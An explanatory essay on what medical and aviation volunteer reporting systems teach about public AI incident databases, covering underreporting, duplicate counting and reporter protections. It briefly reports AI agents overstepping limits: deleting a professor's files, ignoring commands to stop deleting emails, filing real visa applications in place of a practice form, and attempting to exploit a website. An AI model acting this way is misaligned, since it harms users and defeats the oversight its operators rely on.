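# What volunteer reporting systems teach about crowdsourced AI incident monitoring

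## Volunteer reporting systems and the public databases of AI incidents

A volunteer reporting system collects information from people who choose to send it in. Medicine has used such systems since the 1960s to learn of suspected side effects, and aviation has used them since the 1970s to learn of mistakes in the cockpit. Birdwatchers and amateur astronomers also volunteer data to scientists. Since about 2018, a handful of organisations have tried something similar for artificial intelligence by keeping public databases of AI incidents, which are events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or came close to it. They fill these databases from news stories, official documents and submissions from the public. The older systems faced many of the same problems earlier, including unreported events, duplicate reports and counts that can't be converted into rates.

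### Medicine, aviation, birds and galaxies

Drug regulators call their version spontaneous reporting because the reports arrive outside any planned study. People can report a suspected side effect without showing that the drug caused it. In Britain, doctors, pharmacists and patients report to the Yellow Card scheme, which began in 1964 after thalidomide had injured thousands of newborns. The United States has FAERS for medicines and VAERS for vaccines. Patients there report voluntarily, but manufacturers must by law forward the reports they receive. Regulators' staff read the reports, and national agencies send theirs to VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database.

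American pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report hazards and errors, including their own, to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Their reports go to analysts working for NASA, which has no power to punish pilots.

Birdwatchers use eBird, run by the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, to record which species they saw, where they looked and for how long. Local experts review unusual records, and ecologists use the data to map where birds live and track whether their numbers are falling.

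Zooniverse grew out of a 2007 project that asked the public to sort galaxies by shape. Researchers upload images, volunteers answer questions about them, and the researchers combine several volunteers' answers for each image.

Volunteer reporting systems differ in whether other people can observe what was reported. A patient's rash or a near-collision on a runway happens once, and afterwards investigators have only the account and whatever traces survive. A second birdwatcher can visit the same marsh the next morning, though the bird may be gone. A galaxy image stays on the server, where forty people can check the first volunteer's answer. Most AI incidents are like the rash and the near-collision in that others can't observe them afterwards. Screenshots and logs posted by users are a partial exception because other people can inspect them, and the Loss of Control Observatory collects AI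 misbehaviour from posts of this kind.

### Five terms and one deleted syllabus

In early November 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which gathers cases from the news, listed a mishap at the University of Chicago. During a routine editing task, Anthropic's Claude had deleted a year's worth of lecture notes and a syllabus belonging to the law professor William Baude. The files were recoverable.

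The deletion is the *AI incident*. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not, and this would have been one if Baude had stopped Claude just before it deleted the files. The actual case is harder to classify because the notes were recovered. The language model that labels entries for the OECD classified it as an incident on the grounds that harm had already happened, regardless of the recovery. A stricter reader could call it a near miss, and a database that excluded near misses would then omit it.

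A *report* is one person's or one outlet's account of an event. If Baude described the loss online and six newspapers covered it, there would be seven reports of one incident.

*Exposure* is the amount of use during which an event could have happened. In this case, it is the number of times people have let Claude edit files that it was also able to delete. Suppose, hypothetically, that ten people lost files this way. Ten losses in a thousand such tasks would be a reason to withdraw the product, while ten in a billion would compare well with how often people delete files by accident. McGregor (2026) makes the same point about driverless cars in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*. Total crashes could rise even as the cars become safer per mile, because more of them are on the road.

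A *signal* is a pattern in reports that suggests, but does not prove, a new or changed danger and calls for investigation. At least one other story resembles Baude's. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists a February 2026 case in which an OpenClaw agent, a program that acts on its user's accounts, reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta AI, despite commands to stop. Two stories about two products are hardly a pattern, but twenty about one product in the weeks after an update would be, and someone should then investigate the update.

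### Four databases, and what each counts

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, and adopted a working definition that covers both harm and near misses. The main public collections each use their own definition.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) began as a spreadsheet and opened to the public two years later, in November 2020, under the Partnership on AI. The Responsible AI Collaborative, an organisation that exists to run the database, has since taken over. Anyone may submit a report, and human editors review it. The editors also search for cases themselves, which shapes the collection more than a casual reader might guess. Between May and July 2026 they added 148 incident numbers, including a cluster from Kosovo. Atherton explains that reports of manipulated election videos there had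 prompted a search back through the local press, and warns against reading such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

The AIID defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) turns this definition into five questions for editors: whether there is a specific event, whether an AI system can be identified, whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it, whether there was harm or a credible chain of events that nearly led to it, and whether at least one source supports the essentials. A near harm counts only if something independent of the system prevented the outcome, which is stricter than the everyday sense of a close call. A robot that thrashes about until a worker cuts the power qualifies,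 but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not, because its own safeguard prevented the harm. Editors also normally exclude forecasts, benchmark failures, laboratory demonstrations of an attack and ordinary downtime.

The editors prefer court filings, regulators' notices or companies' own disclosures as evidence, followed by independent journalism. They accept a firsthand social media post when it is the only direct evidence and somebody can preserve or corroborate it. They record allegations without ruling on whether they are true, so many titles include "reportedly". McGregor counted 6,173 reports in May 2026, when incident numbers had reached roughly 1,500, or about four reports per incident. By mid-November the newest entry on the front page of the AI Incident Database was Incident 1828, in which a testing firm's AI agents tried to exploit the website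 of the research group Epoch AI. The total number of incidents is probably a little lower than 1,828 because editors retire the numbers of records they merge.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, runs a much larger monitor (AIM). According to the OECD's *AI Incidents*, it entered its first phase in 2023, and it held about 18,935 incidents and hazards in November 2026. Journalists write the source articles, and software does nearly everything else. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the procedure as of 2025. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them by event. One language model discards AI-related events that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles,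 and the majority label is used. Another model writes the title, summary and details from three articles, and checks whether the event is already in the collection. The OECD does not independently verify the articles. It was still developing a way for the public to submit cases.

The OECD defines an incident as an event that causes actual harm to health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights or legally protected rights, or property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a hazard. This category is wide enough to have included a German official's prediction that AI would cost the country 800,000 jobs over 15 years, which the AIID would normally exclude as a forecast. A near miss, if AIM detects it at all, is presumably classed as a hazard too. Much of the tenfold gap in size between the two databases therefore seems to come from their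 different inclusion rules and the speed at which software can add entries, so the gap is a poor guide to how much harm AI is doing.

A third collection, AIAAIC (for AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies), began in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk, according to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository* page, and later became an open public-interest resource. It accepts submissions from the public. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, quote its definition of an incident, which covers sudden events, such as a crisis or a disruption, that cause or might cause harm and have come to public notice. A failure that a company keeps private therefore doesn't count as an incident until it becomes public.

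The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its reports from the AIID, covering 1,600 incidents according to MIT's *How is AI harming us?*, and uses a language model to label each incident by cause, type of risk and severity of harm. The labels are meant to make patterns easier to find. Simon Mylius, who helped build the tool, told TIME that the AIID's mixture of cars, chatbots and everything else makes it "very, very difficult to see patterns over whole datasets". But nobody reviews the labels by hand, so their accuracy depends on the model. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small test of that accuracy. Two experts independently labelled ten incidents, and on severity they agreed only a little more than chance (0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They then settled their differences, and the team compared eight models with the agreed labels.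 Four did worse than chance at assigning the risk levels of the EU AI Act. After the team rewrote the instructions, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched or beat the human level of agreement on all five sets of labels. However, the team used the same ten incidents to rewrite the instructions and to test the models, so the result may overstate the model's accuracy. Matching the experts on severity is also weak evidence of accuracy, because they agreed so little with each other.

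The tracker takes its cases from the AIID, so a trend that appears in both is only one piece of evidence. Any incidents the AIID missed are also missing from the tracker.

### Who has to report

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguished three kinds of reporting in its 2024 paper *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*. Under mandatory reporting, regulations require organisations to report certain incidents, usually to a government agency. Voluntary reporting invites individuals and groups to report incidents, often under set guidelines and usually to an agency or professional body. Citizen reporting is open to the public, journalists and watchdogs. The AIID and AIAAIC are citizen reporting systems, and AIM relies on citizen reporting indirectly, through the press. CSET argued that each kind leaves gaps when used alone, and pointed to healthcare, where reliance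 on voluntary reports had led to missing incidents and data that could not be compared.

When CSET wrote, the United States had no significant legislation on the subject. Both the United States and the European Union now do, though the duties cover only a narrow range of events. Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers "serious incidents": a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. According to Sidhu and colleagues, a company has two days to report an infrastructure disruption, ten days for a death and fifteen for the rest.

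California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, and lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first is tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, and the third is loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The fourth, which doesn't require anyone to have been harmed, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Developers must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, adopts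 California's definition. An earlier version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage.

These triggers all require harm, and mostly grave harm, except for California's deception clause, which New York now shares. The case of Baude's lecture notes falls far short of them. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a stranger case that also seems to fall short. Anthropic had asked a model it was testing to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been breached. Anthropic itself reported the episode.

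In October 2026 the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices that call such events "control incidents". They define a control incident as significant uninstructed action by an AI agent that compromises its operator's limits or oversight, whether or not it affects anyone outside the developer. The practices also define a control near-miss and offer channels for reporting both, but the reports go to the agencies, not to a public database. The White House's AI task force went further and said developers must disclose incidents immediately. In mid-October it put an official in charge of designing the process.

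Some researchers want the law to cover less serious events too, with companies reporting every incident and near miss. They argue that harms that look trivial one at a time can add up to something severe. Others object that more reports mean more work for the companies that write them and the officials who read them. Sidhu and colleagues leave the proper scope as an open problem.

### From event to alarm

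Whether or not the law requires reporting, a report can be lost at several stages before it warns anyone. First, someone must notice that something went wrong and that an AI system was involved. Baude could see that the notes were gone, but a job applicant whom a hiring tool has secretly marked down, as one lawsuit in the AIID alleges, sees only a rejection. Automated monitoring only partly solves this problem. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services by Yan and colleagues (2025) in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

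The person who notices an incident must then decide to tell someone, which takes time and may be embarrassing. An editor or a program has to check that the account is credible and meets the database's definition. The next step is matching, which establishes whether the account describes a new event or one already on file. Counting makes sense only after that, and a count means little until somebody compares it with exposure. Finally, a person has to decide whether the number is high or odd enough to raise an alarm, and that decision is most useful while the system responsible is still in use.

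## How much goes unreported, and why

Underreporting is the share of real events that never reach a reporting system. Measuring it requires finding the events that nobody reported. Medical researchers have done this many times by searching for side effects themselves. Attempts to do the same for AI incidents have been only partial, and their results are much rougher.

### Side effects that never reached the regulator

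The figure people usually quote for the share of drug side effects that go unreported is 94%. It comes from *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006). Hazell and Shakir searched for every study that had estimated under-reporting, by any method, in hospitals or general practice, and found 37 from 12 countries. Researchers in these studies had collected data on side effects intensively instead of waiting for reports to arrive. Hazell and Shakir treated the reactions found this way as the true number and calculated what percentage had never reached the reporting system. The median was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates lay between 82% and 98%.

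That range matters more than the median when correcting for underreporting. If 94% of reactions go unreported, a regulator would multiply the number of reports by about 17 to estimate the number of reactions. The multiplier is less than six at 82% and 50 at 98%. The "true" number also depends on how well researchers searched, and they probably missed reactions that patients never mentioned and nobody wrote down. But a regulator loses little when the thousandth case of a familiar mild rash goes unreported.

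The evidence is mixed on whether the missing reports are mostly about minor reactions. In general practice, a median of 80% of serious reactions went unreported, compared with 95% of all reactions. In hospitals, the median for serious reactions was 95%. Studies of one particular serious reaction to one particular drug found that 85% went unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* gives three more examples. Canada had 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which the skin blisters and peels away, over six years, and only 4% were reported to the national monitoring programme. At an Australian centre, reports were made for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions. In another group of 80 patients with anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction, fewer than half of the cases were reported.

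Experience with medical reporting is a reason to doubt that a really serious AI failure would come to light on its own. It isn't decisive, because a journalist has more to gain from reporting a dramatic case than a busy doctor does.

### A rough estimate for chatbots

Researchers can also measure underreporting without tracing individual cases. In *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022) compared the number of spontaneously reported reactions per 10,000 daily doses sold with the number per 10,000 daily doses in a study that actively looked for reactions. They did this for each of two eye medicines. If the rate in the study is ten times the spontaneously reported rate, about 90% of reactions go unreported.

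Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, attempted something similar for one kind of AI harm. They examined how often chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when people in the United States sought support. OpenAI had said that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied that percentage to their estimate of all American chatbot users, which rose from 34 million a week in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. This gave about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

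They then used charts OpenAI had published to estimate that ChatGPT's default model gave an undesirable response about 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in the next two months and 8% after that. This gave them an estimate of roughly 2.4 million bad conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. They found two matching incidents in the AIID for 2024 and 12 for 2025.

The calculation doesn't show that 99.9999% of these incidents go unreported. OpenAI's percentages came from "challenging" conversations, so applying them to all conversations about suicide probably makes the estimate too high. The calculation also assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. Most importantly, the AIID collects specific events involving harm or near harm, and a poor answer to a distressed person often leads to neither. Even if the estimate were a hundred times too high, though, there would have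 been 24,000 bad conversations in 2024 and two incidents on file. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that surveys and company data are needed for harms this private.

For other AI harms, it is unclear what a complete count would include. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against families. An editor could record the scandal as one incident, in which case it is fully reported, or as a separate incident for each family, in which case almost all of the incidents are missing.

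### Why people keep quiet

William Inman, a doctor who helped set up Britain's Yellow Card scheme, listed "seven deadly sins" to explain why other doctors didn't report. Some were complacent and believed only safe drugs reach the market. Some feared a lawsuit, felt guilty about having harmed a patient, or wanted to save up their cases and publish them. Others didn't know what to report, hesitated to report a mere suspicion, or never got round to it.

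Surveys have since given Inman's list a good deal of support. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updated a 2009 review that had found a strong link between underreporting and what health professionals know and believe. Ignorance, typically the belief that only severe reactions need reporting, was a factor in 95% of the studies in the 2009 review, and diffidence was a factor in 72%. *Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Ethiopia* (Hailu and Mohammed, 2020) reviewed 13 studies and found that about a third of health professionals did not know how to report.

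The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Patients lack knowledge on how to report adverse drug reactions* describes a review of 21 studies in which patients were often unaware of the reporting systems or confused about how they worked. Patients who did report gave reasons that included wanting to spare others the same experience.

Most of these reasons also apply to people who use AI, some of them more strongly. Harm from AI can be harder to notice, for example. A patient can usually feel that something is wrong, even without suspecting the drug. But a recommendation algorithm, as Paeth and colleagues point out, can spread harm so thinly across thousands of people that no individual could observe it. Only a researcher or journalist with data on many users could find and report such a case.

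When users do notice a failure, they often consider it trivial. A chatbot that invents a fact may waste two minutes of its user's time, and few people would fill in a form about that. But popular chatbots have so many users that even a rare error can affect thousands. The AIID's editors have proposed logging such repeats as "variants" of a known incident, which would take less work than a full entry. Near misses are even easier to dismiss. Other high-risk industries routinely collect reports of them, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for doing so in AI.

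Doubt about the cause takes a different form with chatbots than with drugs. A doctor who sees a rash may not know whether the drug or an infection caused it. A chatbot user can save the transcript and prove what the chatbot wrote, which is better evidence than doctors usually have, but the transcript can't show whether the words caused any harm. If a man harms himself after a month of conversations with a chatbot, his family face the same uncertainty about the cause as the doctor, with less training to resolve it. Users may also suspect that the fault was entirely their own because they gave bad instructions.

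Another reason incidents go unreported is that most users have probably never heard of the AIID or AIAAIC, although the AIID has a leaderboard to encourage public submissions. An annoyed user is more likely to complain on social media or press the product's feedback button, which reaches only the company. When researchers looked for AI misbehaviour on X, only a small share of the incidents they found were in the AIID.

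Fear of blame probably discourages reporting most at work. An engineer whose AI agent wiped a database has to explain who gave it access, and a lawyer who filed a brief with invented citations has good reason to hope the court won't check them. Pilots who report their own mistakes get legal protection, but a public AI database can't promise that.

Confidentiality discourages both individuals and companies from reporting. To document a conversation about suicide, a user would have to show it to strangers, and companies have commercial secrets to protect. Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok (2025), in *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble*, searched several AI incident databases in December 2024 and could not find a number of algorithmic-trading incidents. They attribute much of the gap to secrecy, because financial firms report such failures to regulators in confidence, partly to protect their strategies and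 avoid unsettling the market. Secrecy explains well why some incidents never reach the public, but the ones Gupta and colleagues found missing had already appeared in the news or on regulators' websites. Editors must have overlooked those or decided that they were not AI incidents.

### Estimating what two lists both missed

Researchers can sometimes use two incomplete lists of events to estimate how many are missing, even when nobody can search for the missing ones directly. This method, called capture-recapture, is common in ecology. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains it with animals. A biologist catches some, tags them and lets them go, then later catches a second batch. The tagged share of the second batch should roughly equal the share of the whole population caught the first time.

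Here is an invented case with AI incidents. Two databases cover the same year. The first contains 100 incidents and the second 80, and 40 incidents appear in both. The first database therefore has half of the second one's incidents (40 of 80). If it also has half of all incidents, its 100 entries imply a total of 200. The general rule is to multiply the sizes of the two lists and divide by the overlap:

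100 × 80 / 40 = 200

Between them the databases contain 140 different incidents (100 + 80 − 40), so 60 are missing from both.

The estimate is unstable when the overlap is small. Lists of 10 and 8 incidents that share one imply a total of 80, but if they shared two, the total would be 40. A common correction, which Theodoro (2026) attributes to Chapman in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, reduces this problem by adding one to each of the three numbers before the calculation and subtracting one from the result. With one shared incident, the corrected total is about 49. In the larger example, the correction hardly changes the total, which becomes 199.

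The method also assumes that every incident has the same chance of getting onto a list, and that being on one list makes an incident no more likely to be on the other. AI incident databases break both assumptions because they draw on the same news. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there were 500 incidents but journalists covered only 200, and that both databases rely entirely on the news. If the first picks up 100 of the 200 and the second 80, with 40 in common, the estimate is again 200. That is the right number of incidents in the news, but it leaves out the other 300, which had no chance of entering either list and can't be detected from the data.

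Copying between databases makes the estimate worse. If the second database's editors browse the first and add ten incidents from it, the second list grows to 90 and the overlap to 50. The estimated total falls to 180, although the number of incidents hasn't changed. As Theodoro notes, dependence between the lists is the method's known weakness, and any analysis of the lists must make some assumption about that dependence that the data cannot test.

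It helps if the second list comes from a different kind of source. *Enhancing vaccine safety surveillance* (2001) describes an attempt to estimate what share of cases of intussusception, a bowel obstruction, after rotavirus vaccination were reported to VAERS, the American vaccine reporting system. The researchers linked VAERS to data from two planned studies, one case-control and one cohort. Which children appeared in those studies should have depended much less on a doctor's willingness to send in a report. For AI, California's collision records for self-driving cars offer a comparable check on the AIID, but only for one kind of event.

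Nobody seems to have published a count of how many incidents the AI databases share. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM, as they stood in early September 2026, into a set of 9,001 incidents. The AIID and AIAAIC together accounted for 2,872 of these, and AIM added the other 6,129. These totals don't show how many of the 2,872 were also in AIM, which is the number needed for the formula. The merged data are public, so somebody could probably work it out.

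The result would be hard to trust, though. Allmendinger and colleagues had a language model group the records, and told it to keep two records apart if it was unsure whether they described the same incident. This was sensible for their purposes, because wrongly merging two records erases an incident. But every missed match reduces the overlap and raises the estimated total. In the first invented example, if the editors failed to recognise ten of the 40 shared incidents, the estimate would rise from 200 to 267. The shared news sources lower the estimate, and nobody knows which error is larger.

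AIM also started about three years after the AIID. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses several reporting systems to estimate how many deadly incidents none of them recorded, and it can treat those systems as constant because all were active throughout the period. A comparison of AIM and the AIID that includes years before 2023 would need more care.

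### When the reporting rate changes

Underreporting would be less of a problem if the reporting rate stayed constant. As Mengesha and colleagues point out, a stable bias cancels out when one compares two periods. If people report 5% of incidents every year and the number of reports doubles, incidents have doubled too. But if a product causes 1,000 incidents every year and people report 2% of them one year and 6% the next, reports rise from 20 to 60 even though the product is no more dangerous.

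In medicine, one pattern seemed to make such changes predictable, but it has not held up well as a general rule. In 1984 J. C. P. Weber noticed that British reports about anti-inflammatory painkillers tended to rise until about the end of a drug's second year on the market and then fall, even though doctors were not prescribing the drug any less. One explanation is that doctors watch a new drug closely and lose interest once they know its side effects. Others named the pattern the Weber effect, and it became a rule of thumb. In 2014 Keith Hoffman and colleagues examined American reports on 62 drugs approved between 2006 and 2010 and found that most did not follow the pattern.

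AI incident reporting may have a version of the Weber effect, since journalists presumably tire of familiar failures such as invented legal citations, but nobody seems to have tested this. Testing it would be difficult because companies often replace a model within months, so a two-year reporting curve would cover several products. A drop in reports could also mean that a new version had fixed the problem.

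Publicity can change the reporting rate much faster. When it causes a rise in reports without any rise in events, this is called stimulated reporting. An extreme case occurred in New Zealand after the manufacturer of Eltroxin, a thyroid hormone tablet, changed the tablet's inactive ingredients in 2007 but kept the active ingredient the same. Kate Faasse, Tim Cundy and Keith Petrie reported in the *BMJ* in 2009 that the country's monitoring centre had received 14 reports of side effects from the drug over the previous 30 years. In the 18 months after the change, amid heavy media coverage, it received more than 1,400. Faasse's team later found that after television news covered the story, reports rose most for the symptoms the broadcasts had mentioned. Some patients may really have reacted badly to the new tablets, but publicity probably explains a substantial part of the increase.

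Something similar may have happened with chatbots and self-harm. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of matching entries rose from two to 12 in the AIID and from eight to 77 in AIM, while Mengesha and colleagues' estimate of bad conversations grew by a factor of only 1.7. When Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general articles about the problem from the AIM entries, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025, so nearly all of the increase in AIM came from repeated coverage and general articles. The AIID is much smaller but had more individual cases, with two in 2024 and six in 2025.

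The AIID has its own distortions. Mengesha and colleagues also estimated how many harmful conversations each entry represented. The total rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, and two entries accounted for nearly all of the 2025 figure. One of them relied on OpenAI's own statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. When a company publishes statistics about a problem, a database can therefore make its product look as if it suddenly became dangerous.

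### What journalists and companies leave out

All three databases depend heavily on the news. According to Mengesha and colleagues, databases built this way contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or diffuse ones. Allmendinger and colleagues add that large companies from the English-speaking world are overrepresented. So a small firm whose software quietly rejects loan applicants in a country with little technology journalism could stay out of all three databases for years.

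Companies know about some of the failures that journalists miss, but they rarely publish them. The EU's rules on serious incidents won't necessarily change this, because they require companies to report to the authorities, not the public. American securities law requires public disclosure, but only of what a reasonable investor would consider important. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) checked how much of the AIID's record appears in these disclosures. They linked 307 incidents between 2019 and 2026 to 21 listed American companies, then searched the relevant company's annual, quarterly and current reports for the 12 months after each incident.

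Chincholikar and Chawla could identify only four of the 307 incidents (1.3%) in the filings. For three more, a company mentioned a resulting lawsuit or investigation without clearly describing the event. In 278 cases the filings contained only general language about that type of technology or harm, and in 22 they contained nothing relevant. Only 84 of the 278 cases had a passage that covered both the technology and the harm. To check their search, Chincholikar and Chawla read all the relevant filings in full for 40 of the undisclosed incidents and found nothing they had missed.

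The few incidents that companies disclosed mostly involved large sums or legal trouble. The property company Zillow reported charges of about $304 million for winding down a business that had relied on an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported $478 million in restructuring costs at Cruise, its self-driving car company. In their filings, companies identified none of the 57 incidents in which generative AI made an error, and none of the 70 that involved misinformation or other harmful content.

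Allmendinger and colleagues got a similar result from a larger set of incidents, finding that the companies involved had reported 33 of 1,901, or 1.7%. The two studies share many of the same incidents, so the second is not fully independent confirmation. Neither is evidence that companies broke the law, because a chatbot's mistake may well be too small to matter to an investor in Alphabet. Both studies also took incidents from public databases and looked for them in the filings. Finding failures that companies disclosed but journalists ignored would require starting from the filings.

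## How aviation gets people to report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514, approaching Dulles airport near Washington in cloud, misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. The plane hit a mountaintop in Virginia, killing everyone on board. Investigators then learned that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier, narrowly missed the mountain, and discovered the error only after landing. According to NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*, the United pilots had disclosed the mistake through their company's new internal reporting programme, and United had warned its other pilots. There was no established way to pass the warning on to TWA's pilots.

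### The regulator tries first

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American pilots and can suspend their licences, opened its own reporting programme in May 1975. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), if anyone involved in a violation reported it within five days, the agency would waive disciplinary action against everyone involved. The waiver did not cover accidents, crimes, reckless flying, gross negligence or wilful misconduct. But the reports went to the FAA itself, which would keep a reporter's name secret only on written request, and only as far as the law allowed.

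Many people in aviation were reluctant to report their mistakes to the FAA, which could punish them. This soon became obvious, according to William Reynard in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, so the FAA asked NASA, a research agency with no power over pilots, to receive and analyse the reports instead. The two agencies signed an agreement in August 1975, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976. It received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*.

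Nobody seems to have published a figure for the FAA's own programme, so the case that it failed rests on the recollections of people, including Reynard, who worked on the system that replaced it. Still, the FAA handed over the collection of reports within months. Its waiver was broader than the one pilots get today, so the problem was probably that the reports went to the FAA.

### What happens to a report

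A pilot who drifts from the altitude a controller assigned can fill in an ASRS form online or on paper. NASA stamps the date on the form's identification strip, which has the pilot's name and contact details, and sends the strip back. NASA keeps no copy, so the strip is the pilot's proof of having reported. The pilot may need that proof if the FAA learns of the mistake some other way, such as from the controller.

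In that case the FAA can still find that the pilot broke a rule. But under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) it will not impose a fine or suspend the licence if the pilot meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot is unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
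- The pilot can prove that the report went to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or within 10 days of when the pilot noticed it or should have.

The FAA can record a violation even when it waives the penalty, so a pilot can in effect use the waiver only about once every five years.

The waiver covers only the person named on the strip. *NASA clarifies its aviation safety reporting system* (Gilbert, 2007) describes captains who misunderstood this and filed reports "on behalf of myself and the first officer", which left the first officer unprotected. NASA also wants a report from each person because several accounts give a fuller picture of an event.

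Reynard distinguishes this waiver from another protection, a ban on using the report as evidence. The waiver, which lawyers call transactional immunity, spares the pilot a penalty even if the FAA proves the violation from other sources. The ban, called use immunity, stops the FAA from building a case on the report or anything derived from it. Reynard thinks a reporting system could conceivably succeed without the waiver, but not without the ban.

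Neither protection applies to crimes or accidents. NASA's staff screen for both when a report arrives. They leave the names on these reports and send those about crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and those about accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes.

Two analysts read each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, so they can usually understand a colleague's terse account of a bad approach. They assign every report to a broad category and pick out some for detailed analysis. Less than 20% of reports end up in the ASRS database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*.

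If something is unclear, an analyst may call the reporter. The analyst has to do this before NASA returns the identification strip, because afterwards nobody at NASA knows whom to call. Reynard adds that analysts may not contact anyone else to confirm or refute the story, so each report in the database is one person's unverified account. The analysts also record what kept the event from becoming an accident. They then delete the names of people and companies and anything else that could identify the reporter, and NASA destroys the originals. According to the FAA, nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

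When a report describes a hazard that someone could fix, NASA sends an alert to whoever is responsible, but it can't order a repair. In 2023 it passed on a concern about taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport, and the airport replied that it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge so that pilots would not mistake the closed pavement for a taxiway. Another alert that year led the FAA to correct a discrepancy between two charts over the direction of a holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait. ASRS issued 130 alerts in its first quarter, one for every 11 reports, and 36 in February 2026, one for every 246. Many of today's reports presumably describe hazards that NASA and the airlines already know about, or mistakes that no single organisation could fix.

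Reynard believed that most people would stop reporting if they saw no result, so in the 1990s NASA returned the strip with a letter of thanks, blank forms and, where possible, a short personal note from the analyst. It also enclosed the latest issue of *Callback*, a newsletter that has printed anonymous excerpts from reports since 1979. A pilot who reported a confusing clearance could see that somebody had read the report, and other pilots could learn from the mistake.

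### More than two million reports and no rate

ASRS had received over 2.3 million reports by April 2026, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports. Airline and air taxi pilots sent slightly more than half of them, and mechanics sent only 260. NASA says the system normally receives over 10,000 a month, up from about 400 in its early days.

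Reports have increased 25-fold since 1976, but flying has not become 25 times as dangerous. NASA warns against treating its report counts as rates. It receives several thousand reports a year of pilots straying from their assigned altitude, but it can't tell whether that is more than half of all such deviations or a small fraction. The FAA advises against using ASRS reports to study trends in general, partly because some people file mainly to limit their own culpability. The waiver may therefore skew the data towards events in which somebody broke a rule.

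The number of reports also depends on how many flights there are. Reports fell by 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic led to far fewer flights.

Researchers have estimated how complete the reports are for one kind of event. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, cites a study which found that the FAA's various systems captured about 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. In medicine, the typical figure for side effects is closer to 6%. Pilots have little reason to hide a bird strike, because it is nobody's fault and often leaves a dent.

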